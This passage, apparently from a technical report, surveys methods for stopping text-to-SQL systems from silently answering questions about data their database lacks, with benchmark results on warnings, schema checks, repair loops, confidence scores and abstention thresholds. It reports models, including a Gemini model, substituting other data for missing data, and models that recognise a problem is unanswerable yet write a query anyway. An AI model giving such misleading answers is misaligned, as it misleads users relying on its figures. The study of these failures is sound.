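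Most of OpenAI's improvement disappears when the prompt contains a warning. GPT-6.1 Sol then detects 71.7% of flaws and GPT-5.4 detects 70.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Under the assertion prompt, GPT-5.4 detects more flaws (98.1% against 93.2%), but it also writes queries for fewer of the originals (21.9% against 35.2%). Part of its lead may come from a stronger tendency to accept what the prompt asserts. GPT-6.1 Sol's advantage is mainly in checking questions without being told to, which is useful in products whose prompts contain no warning.

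DeepSeek's models don't follow this trend. With a warning, V4.1 Flash detects 62.5% of flaws, compared with 89.8% for the older V3.2. But it writes queries for 92.6% of the originals, compared with 45.5% for V3.2, so it would be the better choice for most companies. The two models may differ in size as well as age.

Size alone doesn't seem to help. The three Qwen3.5 models have 35 billion, 122 billion and 397 billion parameters, and under the plain prompt they detect 39.9%, 35.1% and 31.5% of flaws. With a warning, the smallest model detects the most flaws (78.0%). It also writes queries for the most originals (94.2%, against 73.7% for the largest), so greater caution can't explain its lead. These results cover only one family of models, and Lin and colleagues warn against reading them as a general advantage of small models. On TrustDABench, Qwen3.7-Max scored 14.9% and Qwen3.6 27B only 6.0%,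 which is weak evidence that size does help, because the two models also differ in version.

Training models to reason step by step may also make them worse at declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details and similar problems. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects such models train on most. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, which is consistent with the Qwen3.5 results.

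*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but often don't decline when it isn't. The PremiseSQL results are consistent with this finding. Adding one warning doubles the share of flaws that models report, and some models describe a flaw and then write the query anyway.

Both studies date from 2025 and neither is about databases, so their findings may not hold for current text-to-SQL systems. A reasoning model might use its extra steps to check every column against the question, or to invent a more elaborate substitute for a missing one. PremiseSQL can't show which happens, because Lin and colleagues ran every model with its provider's default settings and didn't vary the amount of reasoning. A direct test would ask one model the same trap and control questions with reasoning on and then off.

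## Checking the question and the query against the schema

A warning in the prompt roughly doubles the share of flaws that models notice, as Lin and colleagues found, but the model that writes the query still has to notice them. Developers can also add separate steps that compare the question or the query with the schema. In the order a system would apply them, the main ones are:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can still get through |
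|---|---|---|---|
| Table retrieval (large databases) | The question and the catalog | The tables that look most relevant | A needed table left out, or a similar table in place of a missing one |
| Answerability check | The question and the schema | A verdict, sometimes with a reason | A missing column that has a plausible substitute |
| Name check | The query and the catalog | A list of names that don't exist | Substitutions, dropped conditions and missing links |
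| Repair | The query and its errors | A new query | A phantom identifier turned into a substitution |

### Judging the question before writing SQL

An answerability check can be a separate classifier or a set of rules in the SQL-generation prompt. *LatentRefusal* (2026) argues for a separate gate that decides whether the system should write any SQL. It argues that prompted refusals depend on the exact wording and can fail when the model is hallucinating, because by then the model has already started to write code.

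In *Query Carefully*, Saxer, Aigner and colleagues (2025) tested how well rules and examples in the prompt get a model to refuse unanswerable questions. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, questions about OncoMX, a cancer research database with 25 tables and 106 columns. The prompt contained the whole schema and "no-answer rules" for when to reply "unanswerable question" instead of writing SQL. Some versions added up to five examples of answerable questions with their queries, unanswerable questions with that reply, or both. A program chose the examples most similar to the new question. If the model returned neither SQL nor the refusal, the system prompted it once more to choose one.

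To test the refusals, Saxer and colleagues had GPT-4o propose questions from the schema, then selected 80 by hand, ten in each of eight categories. They call this set OncoMX-NAQ, for "no-answer questions". The scores below are for the prompt with both kinds of example.

| Category | Example | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Not a question for SQL | Why does the TP53 gene cause cancer in only some patients? | Near perfect |
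| Missing column | What is the 3D structure of the EGFR protein? | Near perfect |
| Outside the database's domain | Which biomarkers does the 2023 Nobel Prize research mention? | Near perfect |
| Missing value | Which genes are overexpressed in Martian cancer tissues? | 0.5 |
| Ambiguous column | What is the score for EGFR in lung cancer? | 0.3 |
| Ambiguous value | Which genes are linked to growth? | Higher than for ambiguous columns |
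| Ambiguous context | Which genes cause it? | 1.0 |
| Ambiguous comparison | Which biomarkers are more reliable? | 0.9 |

Overall, the model detected close to 80% of the questions, compared with a little over a third with only the rules. For missing columns, the rules alone scored about 0.6.

Ten questions per category support only broad claims. Even a score of ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate of about 70%. Five out of ten could reflect a rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%, and three out of ten a rate from about 11% to 60%. The results therefore show fairly clearly that this system detects missing columns better than ambiguous ones, but not that it handles missing values better than ambiguous columns. The overall figure is more precise, with a range of roughly 70% to 87%, but it depends on weighting each category equally.

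Saxer and colleagues emphasize that answerable examples alone helped more than unanswerable examples alone. The same caution applies to this finding, because the scores of 0.49 and 0.43 differ by about five questions.

The score of 0.5 for missing values may not indicate a weakness, because OncoMX-NAQ counts a correct query that returns an empty result as a failure.

The near-perfect score for missing columns has a different problem, because Saxer and colleagues drew the unanswerable examples from the same 80 test questions, leaving out only the one being asked. A question about a missing column could therefore come with several similar questions already marked unanswerable. A company would have to write such examples for its own database, and its users' questions might resemble them less closely.

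To see whether the examples also caused false refusals, the researchers tried the prompts on 99 answerable questions. Accuracy stayed at about 0.6 when they added unanswerable examples. This is reassuring, but the model could still have refused questions that it would otherwise have got wrong, because those refusals don't lower accuracy.

### Judging the question with the query in view

An answerability check can also run after the model has written a query. *SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025) uses three hospital databases to test such checks. Each of its 4,200 items contains a question and a query from one of seven text-to-SQL systems. The checker can keep the query, correct it, or label the question ambiguous or unanswerable.

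In one item, the question asks for a patient's address, which the database doesn't hold. The query selects `admission_location`, a column about where the patient was admitted from, and labels the result `address`. A check that only confirms that column names exist would pass this query. Rejecting it requires comparing the column's meaning with what the question asks for.

Lee and colleagues compared several ways to organize the check, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. One method classifies the question first and checks the query only if the question seems answerable. Another judges the question and the query in a single pass. A hybrid adds the classifier's verdict and reasoning to the input of the single pass, and repeats that pass if a verifier finds a mistake. SCARE has two sets of missing-column questions, one newly written and one adapted from EHRSQL.

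| Method | New missing-column questions caught | EHRSQL missing-column questions caught | Correct queries withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier first | 79.1% | 94.7% | 18.7% |
| Single pass | 53.6% | 60.3% | 0.5% |
| Hybrid | 74.1% | 87.0% | 2.2% |

The separate classifier catches the most missing columns but withholds nearly one in five correct queries. The hybrid keeps most of that benefit and withholds only about one in fifty, so it looks like the best choice for most users.

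The single pass may miss more gaps because a plausible query makes the question look answerable, or because the pass also has to correct the SQL. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

When Lee and colleagues reviewed the errors by hand, they found that models labelled unanswerable questions "ambiguous" about as often as they treated them as answerable. A user whose question was labelled ambiguous would get a pointless request for clarification, which is annoying but less harmful than a wrong answer.

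Saxer and colleagues cite a study of a commercial text-to-SQL product in which 20% of users' questions were problematic for various reasons. At that rate, the separate classifier would block about 150 good questions for every 1,000 asked, even if the system had written a correct query for each.

### Looking up every name

A program can compare the table and column names in a generated query with the database catalog without using a model. Mishra and colleagues built Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL), which does this for Oracle databases.

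SAL reads the table and column names from the catalog when it starts. For each question, it uses keywords to choose relevant tables, adds tables that usually join to them, and puts their columns in the prompt. If no table matches, it includes the whole schema. After the model writes a query, SAL works out which table each alias refers to (an alias is a short name, such as `o` for `orders`). It then looks up every column written in the form `alias.column`, with one of three results:

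- If all the columns exist, SAL accepts the query unchanged.
- If a name seems to lack only a prefix, SAL adds it. `O.ORDERDATE` becomes `O.O_ORDERDATE`, for example.
- If a name has no such match, SAL sends the query back to the model with a list of the invalid names and the valid columns in each table concerned. The model gets up to two retries.

Mishra and colleagues tested SAL with GPT-4o-mini on the same 500 answerable questions that they had used to study guessing without a schema.

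| Setup | Failed with an error | Ran but wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No schema | 488 | 1 | 11 |
| Handwritten schema description | 25 | 165 | 310 |
| SAL | 13 | 174 | 313 |

SAL's accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 62.0% for a handwritten description, so its practical advantage is that nobody has to write and maintain a description. The name check fixed 37 queries, 22 through automatic rewriting and 15 through retries. Without these fixes, accuracy would have been 55.2%.

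The researchers estimate that SAL eliminates 98.7% of the errors caused by invented or misplaced names. The estimate compares SAL with a model that had no schema, so most of the reduction comes from showing the model the real names.

SAL's check examines only names with an alias in front, so it would accept `SELECT AVG(refund_amount) FROM orders` and leave the database to reject it. It also skips aliases that come from nested queries. A full SQL parser could fix both problems and catch some of the phantom identifiers that don't cause an error.

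The automatic rewriting is riskier. SAL accepts any column in the table whose name ends with an underscore followed by the name the model wrote. If a model writes `o.fee` for a handling fee and the table's only similar column is `late_fee`, SAL would change the query to use `o.late_fee` without input from the model or the user.

A name check cannot catch the 174 queries that ran but returned a wrong result. Mishra and colleagues report that an extra retry, triggered when a result differed from the reference answer, fixed none of them. In ordinary use there is no reference answer, so they suggest plausibility checks, such as checking whether more than half of the values in a result are missing. An average of cancelled orders would probably pass these checks because it is a plausible number.

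A name check also fails to detect missing links between tables. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (2025) introduces MapleDoctor, a tool that also checks joins. If a query joins two columns with no declared link, MapleDoctor reports an error when the columns have no values in common. This would catch a join between order numbers and campaign names, but it would miss the join on `department` in the university database that Sullutrone and colleagues use, because teachers and courses share departments.

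### When repair hides the gap

If the database rejects `refund_amount`, the shop manager at least knows that the query failed. A repair loop sends the error back to the model to get a query that runs. This helps when the data exists under another name. But if the data doesn't exist, no query can be right, so a repaired query that runs must have replaced the missing item or left it out.

*SCARE* points out that research on SQL correction generally assumes every question has an answer. Several methods from 2026 still make that assumption. *MIRA* defines correction as producing a query whose result matches that of a correct reference query. The repair prompt in *SIRIUS-SQL* lists unknown columns and missing tables, then tells the model to fix them while preserving the query's original intent. According to *SafeQL*, error messages let a system turn an invalid query into one that runs and is faithful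 to what the user meant, but those two goals conflict for the refund question.

If a query uses a column that doesn't exist anywhere in the database, MapleDoctor first looks for a real column with a similar spelling to substitute, and calls a model only if it can't find one. But similar spelling is weak evidence of similar meaning. For example, `birth_date` and `death_date` differ by only three letters. If a hospital table has `death_date` but no `birth_date`, MapleDoctor might substitute one for the other, depending on how close a match it requires.

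None of these works measures how often repair replaces a made-up table or column name with a real one when the question asks about something that isn't in the schema. Tests on answerable questions, however, show that removing errors is much easier than getting the right answer.

Saxer and colleagues tried a loop that let the model correct a failed query up to three times. It eliminated the database errors but increased the number of incorrect results. SAL's results were similar. It had 12 fewer failed queries than the handwritten description, but only 3 more correct ones and 9 more that ran but gave wrong results. Repair may not explain all of this difference, because the two setups also gave the model different parts of the schema.

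The study behind MapleDoctor tested a simpler loop on BIRD questions, asking GPT-3.5 to rewrite any query that failed, returned nothing or returned missing values. The loop removed 55 of 79 schema errors (about 70%) but corrected only 23.1% of all the incorrect queries it tried to repair. *LitE-SQL* (2025) also reports that self-correction greatly reduced "no such column" errors and almost eliminated "no such table" errors in larger models. The paper interprets this as better "semantic alignment" between question and query, but the error counts alone don't show that.

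If a repair loop also removed 70% of schema errors on trap questions, 70% of those visible failures would become misleading results. The real figure could be lower, since a model might find no suitable substitute or might refuse when it sees the list of valid columns. Researchers could measure it by running the same trap questions with and without repair.

Repair can also break correct queries. The same BIRD study tested four methods that had the model revise every query, and on average they fixed 147 queries and broke 51. In one case, the model changed a correct query for club members in the state of Maryland to look for a city called Maryland. The simpler loop fixed 75 queries and broke only 4, so it seems wise to leave a query alone unless something suggests it is wrong.

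However, an empty result is a poor reason to rewrite a query. A loop that kept changing the manager's query about Iceland until it returned rows would eventually give her orders she hadn't asked about. According to *SafeQL*, many benchmarks treat empty results as errors, and *SIRIUS-SQL* classes them separately from clean results.

A safer loop would use the catalog to decide how to handle an invalid name. If the column exists in another table, which MapleDoctor already checks, the model probably chose the wrong table, and repairing the query makes sense. If no table has the column, the loop should check whether any existing column holds the requested data, and allow for the possibility that none does. When it replaces a column name, it should tell the user, because the original error may be the only sign that something was missing.

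### When the model sees only part of the schema

On a large database, the answerability check covers only the tables in the prompt. *RASL* (Eben, Ahmad and Lau, 2025) gives the example of a company with 10,000 tables of 50 columns each. Half a million columns won't fit in a prompt, so a retriever has to select a few tables first. A column can then be missing from the prompt even though the database has it.

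RASL, developed at Amazon, splits the schema into small pieces, such as table names, column names and descriptions. It stores each piece as a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small language model turns the question into keywords, and the system searches for each keyword separately. It keeps the matching pieces from the 50 best tables. A larger model then predicts which of these tables are relevant, and the system loads all the columns of those tables for the final query.

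Eben and colleagues combined the Spider databases into one large catalog and did the same for BIRD. The first five tables RASL retrieved included about 97% of the tables that the correct queries needed. On Fiben, a financial database with 152 tables and no descriptions, the figure was only 69.1%, and allowing 15 tables raised it to just 69.2%.

On Fiben, then, nearly a third of the needed tables never reach the model that writes the query, so that model can determine only whether the data is missing from the tables it received.

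RASL's first search on Fiben found 90.6% of the needed tables, but the larger model then discarded some of them. When a model finds no suitable column, the system could recover many of the missing tables by checking the first search's full results before it reports that the schema lacks the data.

A retriever can also make it harder to notice that a table or column is missing from the schema, because it returns its closest matches even when nothing fits. For the refund question, it would probably return the orders and payments tables, which are also the ones the model is most likely to take a substitute from.

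### Inventing a schema to search for the real one

CRUSH, a retrieval method from 2023, deliberately uses phantom identifiers. As Eben and colleagues describe it, a language model first invents a schema that would answer the question, and the system then looks for real columns with similar names. For refunds, the model might invent `refunds.amount`, which could lead the search to a real column called `credit_notes.value`. The invented name does no harm because it is only a search term, and the prompt for the final query contains only real columns.

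Eben and colleagues object that a bad guess can mislead the whole search. For a BIRD question about Amy Firth's hometown, CRUSH invented five columns, all in a table called `person`, and the search favoured tables about people, including employees and film actors. The answer is in the tables of student club members and postal codes, which CRUSH ranked about 30th and RASL ranked third and fourth. RASL's own keywords also included "person", so its advantage here probably came from searching for each keyword separately. Eben and colleagues also criticize CRUSH for using only column names, which works badly when a company's names are unusual and the useful information is in the descriptions.

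RASL's overall lead depends heavily on its second step, in which the larger model selects tables. On BIRD, the full system found 97.5% of the needed tables in its top five, against 70.6% for the better version of CRUSH. Without the selection step, RASL found 70.5%. When Eben and colleagues added the same step to the other methods, the best of them reached 93.4%. The criticism of CRUSH is reasonable, but an invented schema still seems useful for search if a model checks the results afterwards.

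### Searching the catalog before reporting a gap

An agent, meaning a model that can run several queries before it answers, doesn't have to rely on one retrieval. It can search the catalog itself. In many databases, a search for refunds could begin like this:

```
SELECT table_name, column_name
FROM information_schema.columns
WHERE column_name LIKE '%refund%'
   OR column_name LIKE '%return%'
   OR column_name LIKE '%credit%'
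```

If this finds nothing, the agent can try abbreviations such as `rfnd` and search the column descriptions. It should also look at the data, because refunds may be stored as rows with "refund" in the `type` column of a `payments` table, which a search of column names would miss.

Some text-to-SQL systems already explore databases in this way. *ReEx-SQL* (2025) uses query results to guide a model through the database's structure while the model reasons. *SDE-SQL* (2025) has a model run small diagnostic queries when its first query returns nothing, to find the cause and test possible fixes before changing the query. Both use exploration to reach a working query, but the same searches could support a refusal if the system let the model stop when it found nothing.

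Exploring the data first doesn't guarantee an honest answer, though. In TrustDABench, the Gemini model that averaged four performance scores had found them by searching the workbook, then used their average in place of the missing data.

A catalog search that finds nothing also doesn't prove that a table doesn't exist, because the database account may not be able to see every table. The Oracle catalog view that SAL reads, for example, lists only the tables owned by the connected user. Refund records could be in tables that belong to the accounts department. An accurate reply to the manager would be, "I searched the tables this account can see for refunds, returns and credits, and found none." She would then know to ask the accounts department or request wider access.

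## Declining when the system is unsure

Besides searching the catalog for the missing item, a system can estimate how likely its own query is to be correct and withhold it if the estimate is too low. This might catch a substitution that passes every name check. But a model can be just as confident in a substitution as in a correct query, in which case the estimate won't reveal the error.

### How sure is sure enough

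The penalty score that Lee and colleagues use for TrustSQL implies a threshold. Let p be the chance that the query is correct. A correct query earns 1 point and a wrong one costs c points, so answering earns this much on average:

p − c(1 − p)

If the database can certainly answer the question, declining earns 0. Answering therefore pays only if the expression above is positive, which means:

p > c / (1 + c)

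The bar is 50% at c = 1 and 91% at c = 10.

Declining is worth more if the question might be a trap. Let u be the chance that the database cannot answer it. Declining then earns a point with probability u, so answering pays only if p − c(1 − p) > u, or:

p > (c + u) / (1 + c)

Suppose u is the chance that a question has no answer, p is the chance that the system's query is correct, and c is the penalty for a wrong query. Raising u from 0 to 20% raises the minimum p for answering from 50% to 60% at c = 1, but only from 91% to 93% at c = 10. The bigger effect is on p itself. No query can be correct if the question has no answer, so p can't exceed 1 − u. At u = 20%, p is at most 80%, so a system with c = 10 should decline however good its SQL looks.

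Together, the two limits imply that answering can be better than declining only if u, the chance that the data is missing, is below 1/(2 + c). This threshold is one third at c = 1 and one twelfth at c = 10, so a hospital that sets c at 10 should withhold any query when u is above about 8%. This is a good reason to estimate u separately, for example with an answerability check, rather than rely on a single confidence score.

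The formulas are valid only if p is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the queries the system rates at 90% are correct. Raw confidence scores seldom are, so developers usually have to correct them with labelled examples.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes a query one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads these probabilities:

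H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If the model gives two column names a probability of 50% each, the entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If it gives one 98% and the other 2%, the entropy is 0.10.

A query contains many tokens, so the system has to combine their values. Lee and colleagues tried two methods, taking either the highest entropy of any token or the lowest probability among the model's top choices. Both treat a query as only as reliable as its weakest token. An average can hide a token with low probability. If the model gives 39 of a query's 40 tokens a probability of 99% and the column name only 30%, the geometric average is still 96%. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a compromise that gives less weight to formatting and aliases and more to joins and conditions.

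A missing column should raise the entropy if the model spreads probability across several poor replacements. But the shop's schema has only one column that holds money, `amount`, so a model asked for the average refund may give that name nearly all the probability. Token probabilities measure how predictable the next token is once the model has started writing a query, so they don't directly measure whether the finished query answers the question.

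Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of one task, can make the signal even weaker. In *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to list the tables and columns each question needs. The model's token probabilities were close to 1 for both right and wrong choices, so the researchers gave up on this signal.

### Entropy on hospital questions

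Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, had more success with this approach. They fine-tuned models from the T5 and Llama 3 families and also tested DAIL-SQL, a system that prompts GPT-4 with similar solved questions. They measured the fine-tuned models' uncertainty by the highest token entropy. GPT-4's full probabilities aren't available, so for DAIL-SQL they used the average log-probability of the tokens.

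One of their test sets is EHRSQL, the benchmark of hospital questions, which includes questions that the database can't answer. Another uses a cleaned-up version of Spider to test the models on databases that were not in the training data. The researchers used part of each test set to fit a classifier that separates right from wrong queries by their scores, then measured it on the rest. The table gives results from the extended version of the study for their best type of classifier. Every column except "Errors caught" is a share of all questions.

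| Model and test | Correct before filtering | Errors caught | Correct but withheld | Correct and returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, hospital | 71.2% | 91.9% | 8.6% | 62.6% |
| DAIL-SQL, hospital | 54.2% | 79.3% | 10.5% | 43.7% |
| T5-3B, new databases | 70.9% | 81.6% | 44.4% | 26.5% |
| DAIL-SQL, new databases | 76.5% | 98.2% | 57.7% | 18.8% |

Out of 1,000 hospital questions, T5-3B would return 626 correct answers and about 23 wrong ones. Out of 1,000 questions on new databases, it would return about 54 wrong answers and only roughly 265 correct ones, because the classifier withholds most of the good queries. The number of correct answers on new databases varied a lot between training runs. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own database could expect something closer to the hospital result, while a model that has never seen the company's schema would perform closer to the result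 on new databases.

Somov and Tutubalina also found that their classifier was more likely to flag queries for unanswerable hospital questions than wrong queries for answerable ones. This is encouraging for trap questions, but some of the unanswerable questions in EHRSQL need outside knowledge, so the result isn't about missing columns alone. Entropy may also rise on an unanswerable question because it is unlike the questions with queries that the model was trained on. The refund question is worded like any other question about orders, so it might not cause the same rise.

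The raw scores were poorly calibrated. Somov and Tutubalina measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Always predicting 50% gives 0.25, and DAIL-SQL's raw scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, got 0.239. Isotonic regression, which adjusts the scores to match the accuracy observed on labelled examples, reduced this to 0.152. For T5-3B, it reduced the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.106. But the models remained badly calibrated when the test involved new databases or new query structures, so a 91% confidence threshold is unreliable if the scores were calibrated on a different kind of question.

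Somov and Tutubalina found no clear relationship between a model's confidence in a wrong query and either the query's length or the number of tables and columns in it. They had expected models to be less confident in long, complicated mistakes.

### Disagreement among sampled queries

Developers who can't see token probabilities can ask a model the same question several times, with some randomness, and compare the queries it writes. Lee and colleagues tested a strict rule, under which the system answers only if five sampled queries all agree. Under a less strict rule, the system runs the queries, groups those that return the same result, and uses the largest group's share of the queries as the confidence score.

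If the system samples several queries for the refund question, one might average cancelled orders, another might average all orders, and a third might use `refund_amount`. The system would then decline because the queries differ.

This fails if the model usually makes the same substitution. If it averages cancelled orders in 95% of samples, all five samples will do so 77% of the time. The softer rule would give the query a confidence score of about 95%, however many samples the system takes.

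Different substitutions can also agree by accident. For the question about Mrs. Monahan's serious allergies, one query might search the descriptions for "serious", another for "severe" and a third for "life-threatening". If the descriptions contain none of those words, all three queries would return zero, and the system would count this as perfect agreement.

### Classifiers on the model's internal states

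A model processes the question and the schema before it writes anything. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. If nothing in the schema corresponds to the word "refund", the hidden states may contain a trace of the mismatch, even if the model then writes a confident query. This is plausible because research from 2025 found that reasoning models often recognize internally that a problem is unsolvable and answer anyway.

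*LatentRefusal* tests the idea on two open 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama and Qwen families. The model reads the schema and the question once, and a small classifier uses the hidden states from a middle layer to estimate the chance that the question is answerable. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system declines without writing any SQL. Only the classifier needs training, which takes about 300 labelled examples and ten minutes on one GPU.

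The classifier has to find a small mismatch in a prompt that is mostly schema. On one dataset, a simple linear classifier got an F1 score of 70.4%, while the full design, which filters out irrelevant parts of the schema, got 87.1%. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of items that should be flagged that are found.

Averaged over four datasets, the method scored 88.5% with Llama and 88.8% with Qwen. A method based on disagreement among ten sampled queries scored 69.3% and 70.0%, and needed ten passes through the model instead of one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling because *LatentRefusal* compared the text of the queries rather than their results, so two queries with the same meaning but different wording could count as a disagreement. The paper cites safety and cost as reasons for not running the queries.

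These averages don't show how well the method detects missing columns. One of the four datasets tests reading comprehension and has no databases, another tests ambiguous wording, and a third is private. The fourth, TriageSQL, mixes questions whose database lacks the needed data with other types. The Qwen version had 85.0% accuracy, 77.2% precision and 99.8% recall on TriageSQL, which implies that it was right on almost all questions in one class (answerable or unanswerable) and wrong on about 30% of the other. The paper's wording suggests that the 30% are answerable questions that the system refused, which would be a serious drawback for most businesses.

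*LatentRefusal* also reports that the classifier sometimes fails to flag a question when the needed column is missing but a similar one exists, such as `revenue` when the question needs `gross_profit`. In these cases, the model is most likely to make a convincing substitution. The method requires access to the model's hidden states, so it can't be used with models available only through a provider's interface, and the classifier needs retraining for each new setting.

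### Stopping during schema linking

Chen and colleagues also use hidden states, but they check the model while it is choosing tables and columns. Their system, Reliable Text-to-SQL (RTS), uses classifiers to find "branching points", the tokens at which the model's list of tables and columns first departs from the correct one. To train the classifiers, they compared the model's lists with the correct ones, marked each wrong token, replaced it with the right one and let the model continue. More than 90% of the faulty lists had only one or two branching points, so a few corrections as the model writes the list can repair most of them.

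When RTS detects a likely branching point, it can stop, ask a second model whether the table or column is relevant, or ask a person. Stopping is the safest option on BIRD's development questions. Without RTS, the model listed exactly the right tables 79.7% of the time. With RTS, it declined 31.9% of the questions and was right on 98.9% of the rest. The declined questions included about one in six of those it would have got right. Asking a second model reduced these false refusals considerably, but accuracy on the questions it answered fell to 90.8%.

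Asking a person worked better. With that help, the model got the tables right for 96.9% of questions and the columns for 96.0%. A model with 7 billion parameters then wrote correct queries for 64.7% of questions, compared with 55.8% for the best published method using the same model. The person only has to confirm whether a table or column is relevant. In a small study, students with no SQL experience did this nearly as well as students who knew SQL, though they had more trouble with the hardest questions.

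However, RTS assumes that a correct list of tables and columns exists. The researchers restrict the model's output to names in the schema and did not test unanswerable questions. On the refund question, RTS might detect a problem and ask the manager whether `orders` is relevant. If she says yes, the model continues with `orders` as a substitute for the missing table. If she says no, RTS asks her for the name of the correct table, which doesn't exist. A "none of these" option would fix this, and choosing it would be evidence that the data is missing.

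### Choosing a threshold from labelled examples

Conformal abstention is a way to set the threshold so that the error rate stays below a chosen bound. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, study a simple version. The system samples 50 queries for each question, groups them by result and uses the share in the largest group as its confidence. A developer runs it on n questions and labels each answer right or wrong. The rule then picks the lowest threshold that satisfies:

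(W + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here W is the number of wrong answers the system would return at that threshold, and α is the bound. With 99 questions and a bound of 10%, W can be at most 9. If no threshold satisfies the rule, the system declines every question.

The method guarantees that, on average, the chance of returning a wrong answer to the next question is at most α. This holds even if the confidence score isn't a calibrated probability or predicts correctness poorly, but with a poor score the system has to decline more questions to stay within the bound.

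The guarantee is easy to misread, because a refusal counts as a question without an error. Suppose a system declines 80 of 100 questions and gets 10 of the other 20 wrong. Its error rate by this measure is 10%, yet half the answers users see are wrong. A company should also ask what share of the returned answers is correct.

The method also assumes that future questions come from the same source as the labelled ones, and in the same way. A benchmark such as Spider contains no trap questions, so if the threshold is set on it, the guarantee doesn't cover them. Suppose a system returns wrong answers to 5% of answerable questions and writes a query for half of the traps. If a fifth of users' questions are traps, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%, which exceeds a 10% bound. Moving the system to a new database also breaks the assumption.

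### When the labels are wrong

A conformal guarantee also depends on accurate labels. Systems that measure confidence by comparing query results usually label answers by execution accuracy on a single database, where two queries with different meanings can return the same results by coincidence. For instance, a query that groups the shop's orders by customer name instead of `customer_id` gives the right totals until two customers have the same name.

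Liu and colleagues measured the effect with four SQL-specialized models and 508 reworded Spider questions. They set the bound at 10% using labels from the benchmark's own database, then judged the same answers with a stricter test that requires matching results on dozens of alternative databases. The error rate was 2.73 to 10.23 percentage points higher under the stricter test than under the system's own labels.

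The stricter test also has errors. For two of the models, two SQL experts judged every distinct answer from one run without seeing the automatic labels. The table shows the error rates based on their judgments, for the same nominal 10% bound.

| How answers were judged | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| The stricter test | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| The experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

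The experts judged that the systems returned wrong answers up to twice as often as the bound allowed. The stricter test passed too many answers from one model and too few from the other. It rejected many answers that the experts accepted, and the experts judged 15% to 18% of the answers it passed to be wrong.

Faulty reference queries are part of the problem. For example, the reference query for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward searches for his name in lower case and finds nothing, so a model that returns his number is labeled "wrong". Liu and colleagues estimate that about 17.5% of the 508 questions have a defective reference query. The exact figures may not carry over to other settings, since the study covers one family of benchmarks and all four models derive from Qwen, but any system that takes its labels from faulty reference queries would have the same weakness.

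### Labels for trap questions

A trap question has no reference query, so running queries can't produce a label for it. The simplest solution is to add known traps to the labelled examples and count every query on them as wrong. This avoids accidental matches, but if a trap turns out to be answerable, the method counts good queries as errors and sets the threshold higher than necessary.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose an analyst who prepares the shop's examples doesn't notice that refunds are missing from the database and writes a reference query that averages cancelled orders. The model's substitution would then match the reference and be labelled "correct", so the misleading figure would count as a success under the guarantee. A stricter comparison of results would not reveal the mistake.

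The labelled set also needs about the same share of trap questions as users really ask, and they need to be equally difficult. When Liu and colleagues paired each question with the schema of an unrelated database, the system answered at most 11% of the questions. This result may not show that disagreement detects missing data. Their description suggests that they set the threshold on the mismatched questions themselves. If so, nearly every label would be "wrong", and the 10% bound alone would force the system to decline about 90% of the questions. An unrelated schema also offers few tempting substitutes, so the result is weak evidence about the refunds case.

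Confident substitutions limit what any threshold can do. When all 50 samples make the same substitution, the wrong answer scores as high as the best correct ones. If more than a tenth of the labelled questions are traps of this kind, no threshold can meet a 10% bound, and the system must decline every question. To do better, it needs a signal that separates substitutions from correct answers, such as a search of the catalog for the missing column.

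## What this means for people who rely on the answers

None of these safeguards stops every substitution, so some wrong figures will reach the people who asked. A phantom identifier mostly wastes the shop manager's time, because she has to ask a colleague or give up. After a substitution, she may use a wrong figure, such as €60, to decide how much to set aside for returns. The mistake might come to light months later, when the accounts department's records show a different figure, or not at all.

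The harm this does depends on how often people ask for data the database doesn't contain and how often they notice that an answer is wrong. Researchers have measured both only roughly.

### How often people ask for data that isn't there

Sullutrone and colleagues cite two earlier works when they write that a substantial fraction of real users' questions are ambiguous or unanswerable. In one of those works, Floratou and colleagues report that most of the customers they consulted planned to use compact, very informal language. Questions written that way are likely to be ambiguous, but we can learn little from this about missing columns.

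*Evaluating the Data Model Robustness of Text-to-SQL Systems* (Fürst, Kosten and colleagues, 2024) describes FootballDB, a public system for questions about football World Cups. Several hundred people asked it about 6,000 questions around the time of the 2022 tournament. Many wanted to know which clubs players had played for, who had coached them and which leagues were in the first division. The original data didn't cover these topics, so the team added 1,874 clubs, 1,966 coaches and 89 leagues.

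This shows that real users do ask for missing data, but a list of popular topics doesn't measure how often they do. The rate probably also depends on who the users are. Football fans had no reason to know what the database held, whereas a manager who uses the same system every week will learn which questions it can answer.

Saxer and colleagues cite a study of a commercial product that found problems of various kinds in 20% of questions, so at most 20% of those questions involved missing data. Even the operators of long-running systems may not have a better figure. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes a company system that ran for about two years without counting how often it had to redirect users to a different question. Wu calls that count the one measurement the team should have taken.

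Silent substitutions also make the rate harder to measure. If FootballDB had returned a player's national team when someone asked for his club, the log would have shown a successful query, and the developers might not have learned that people wanted club data.

### Whether people notice a wrong answer

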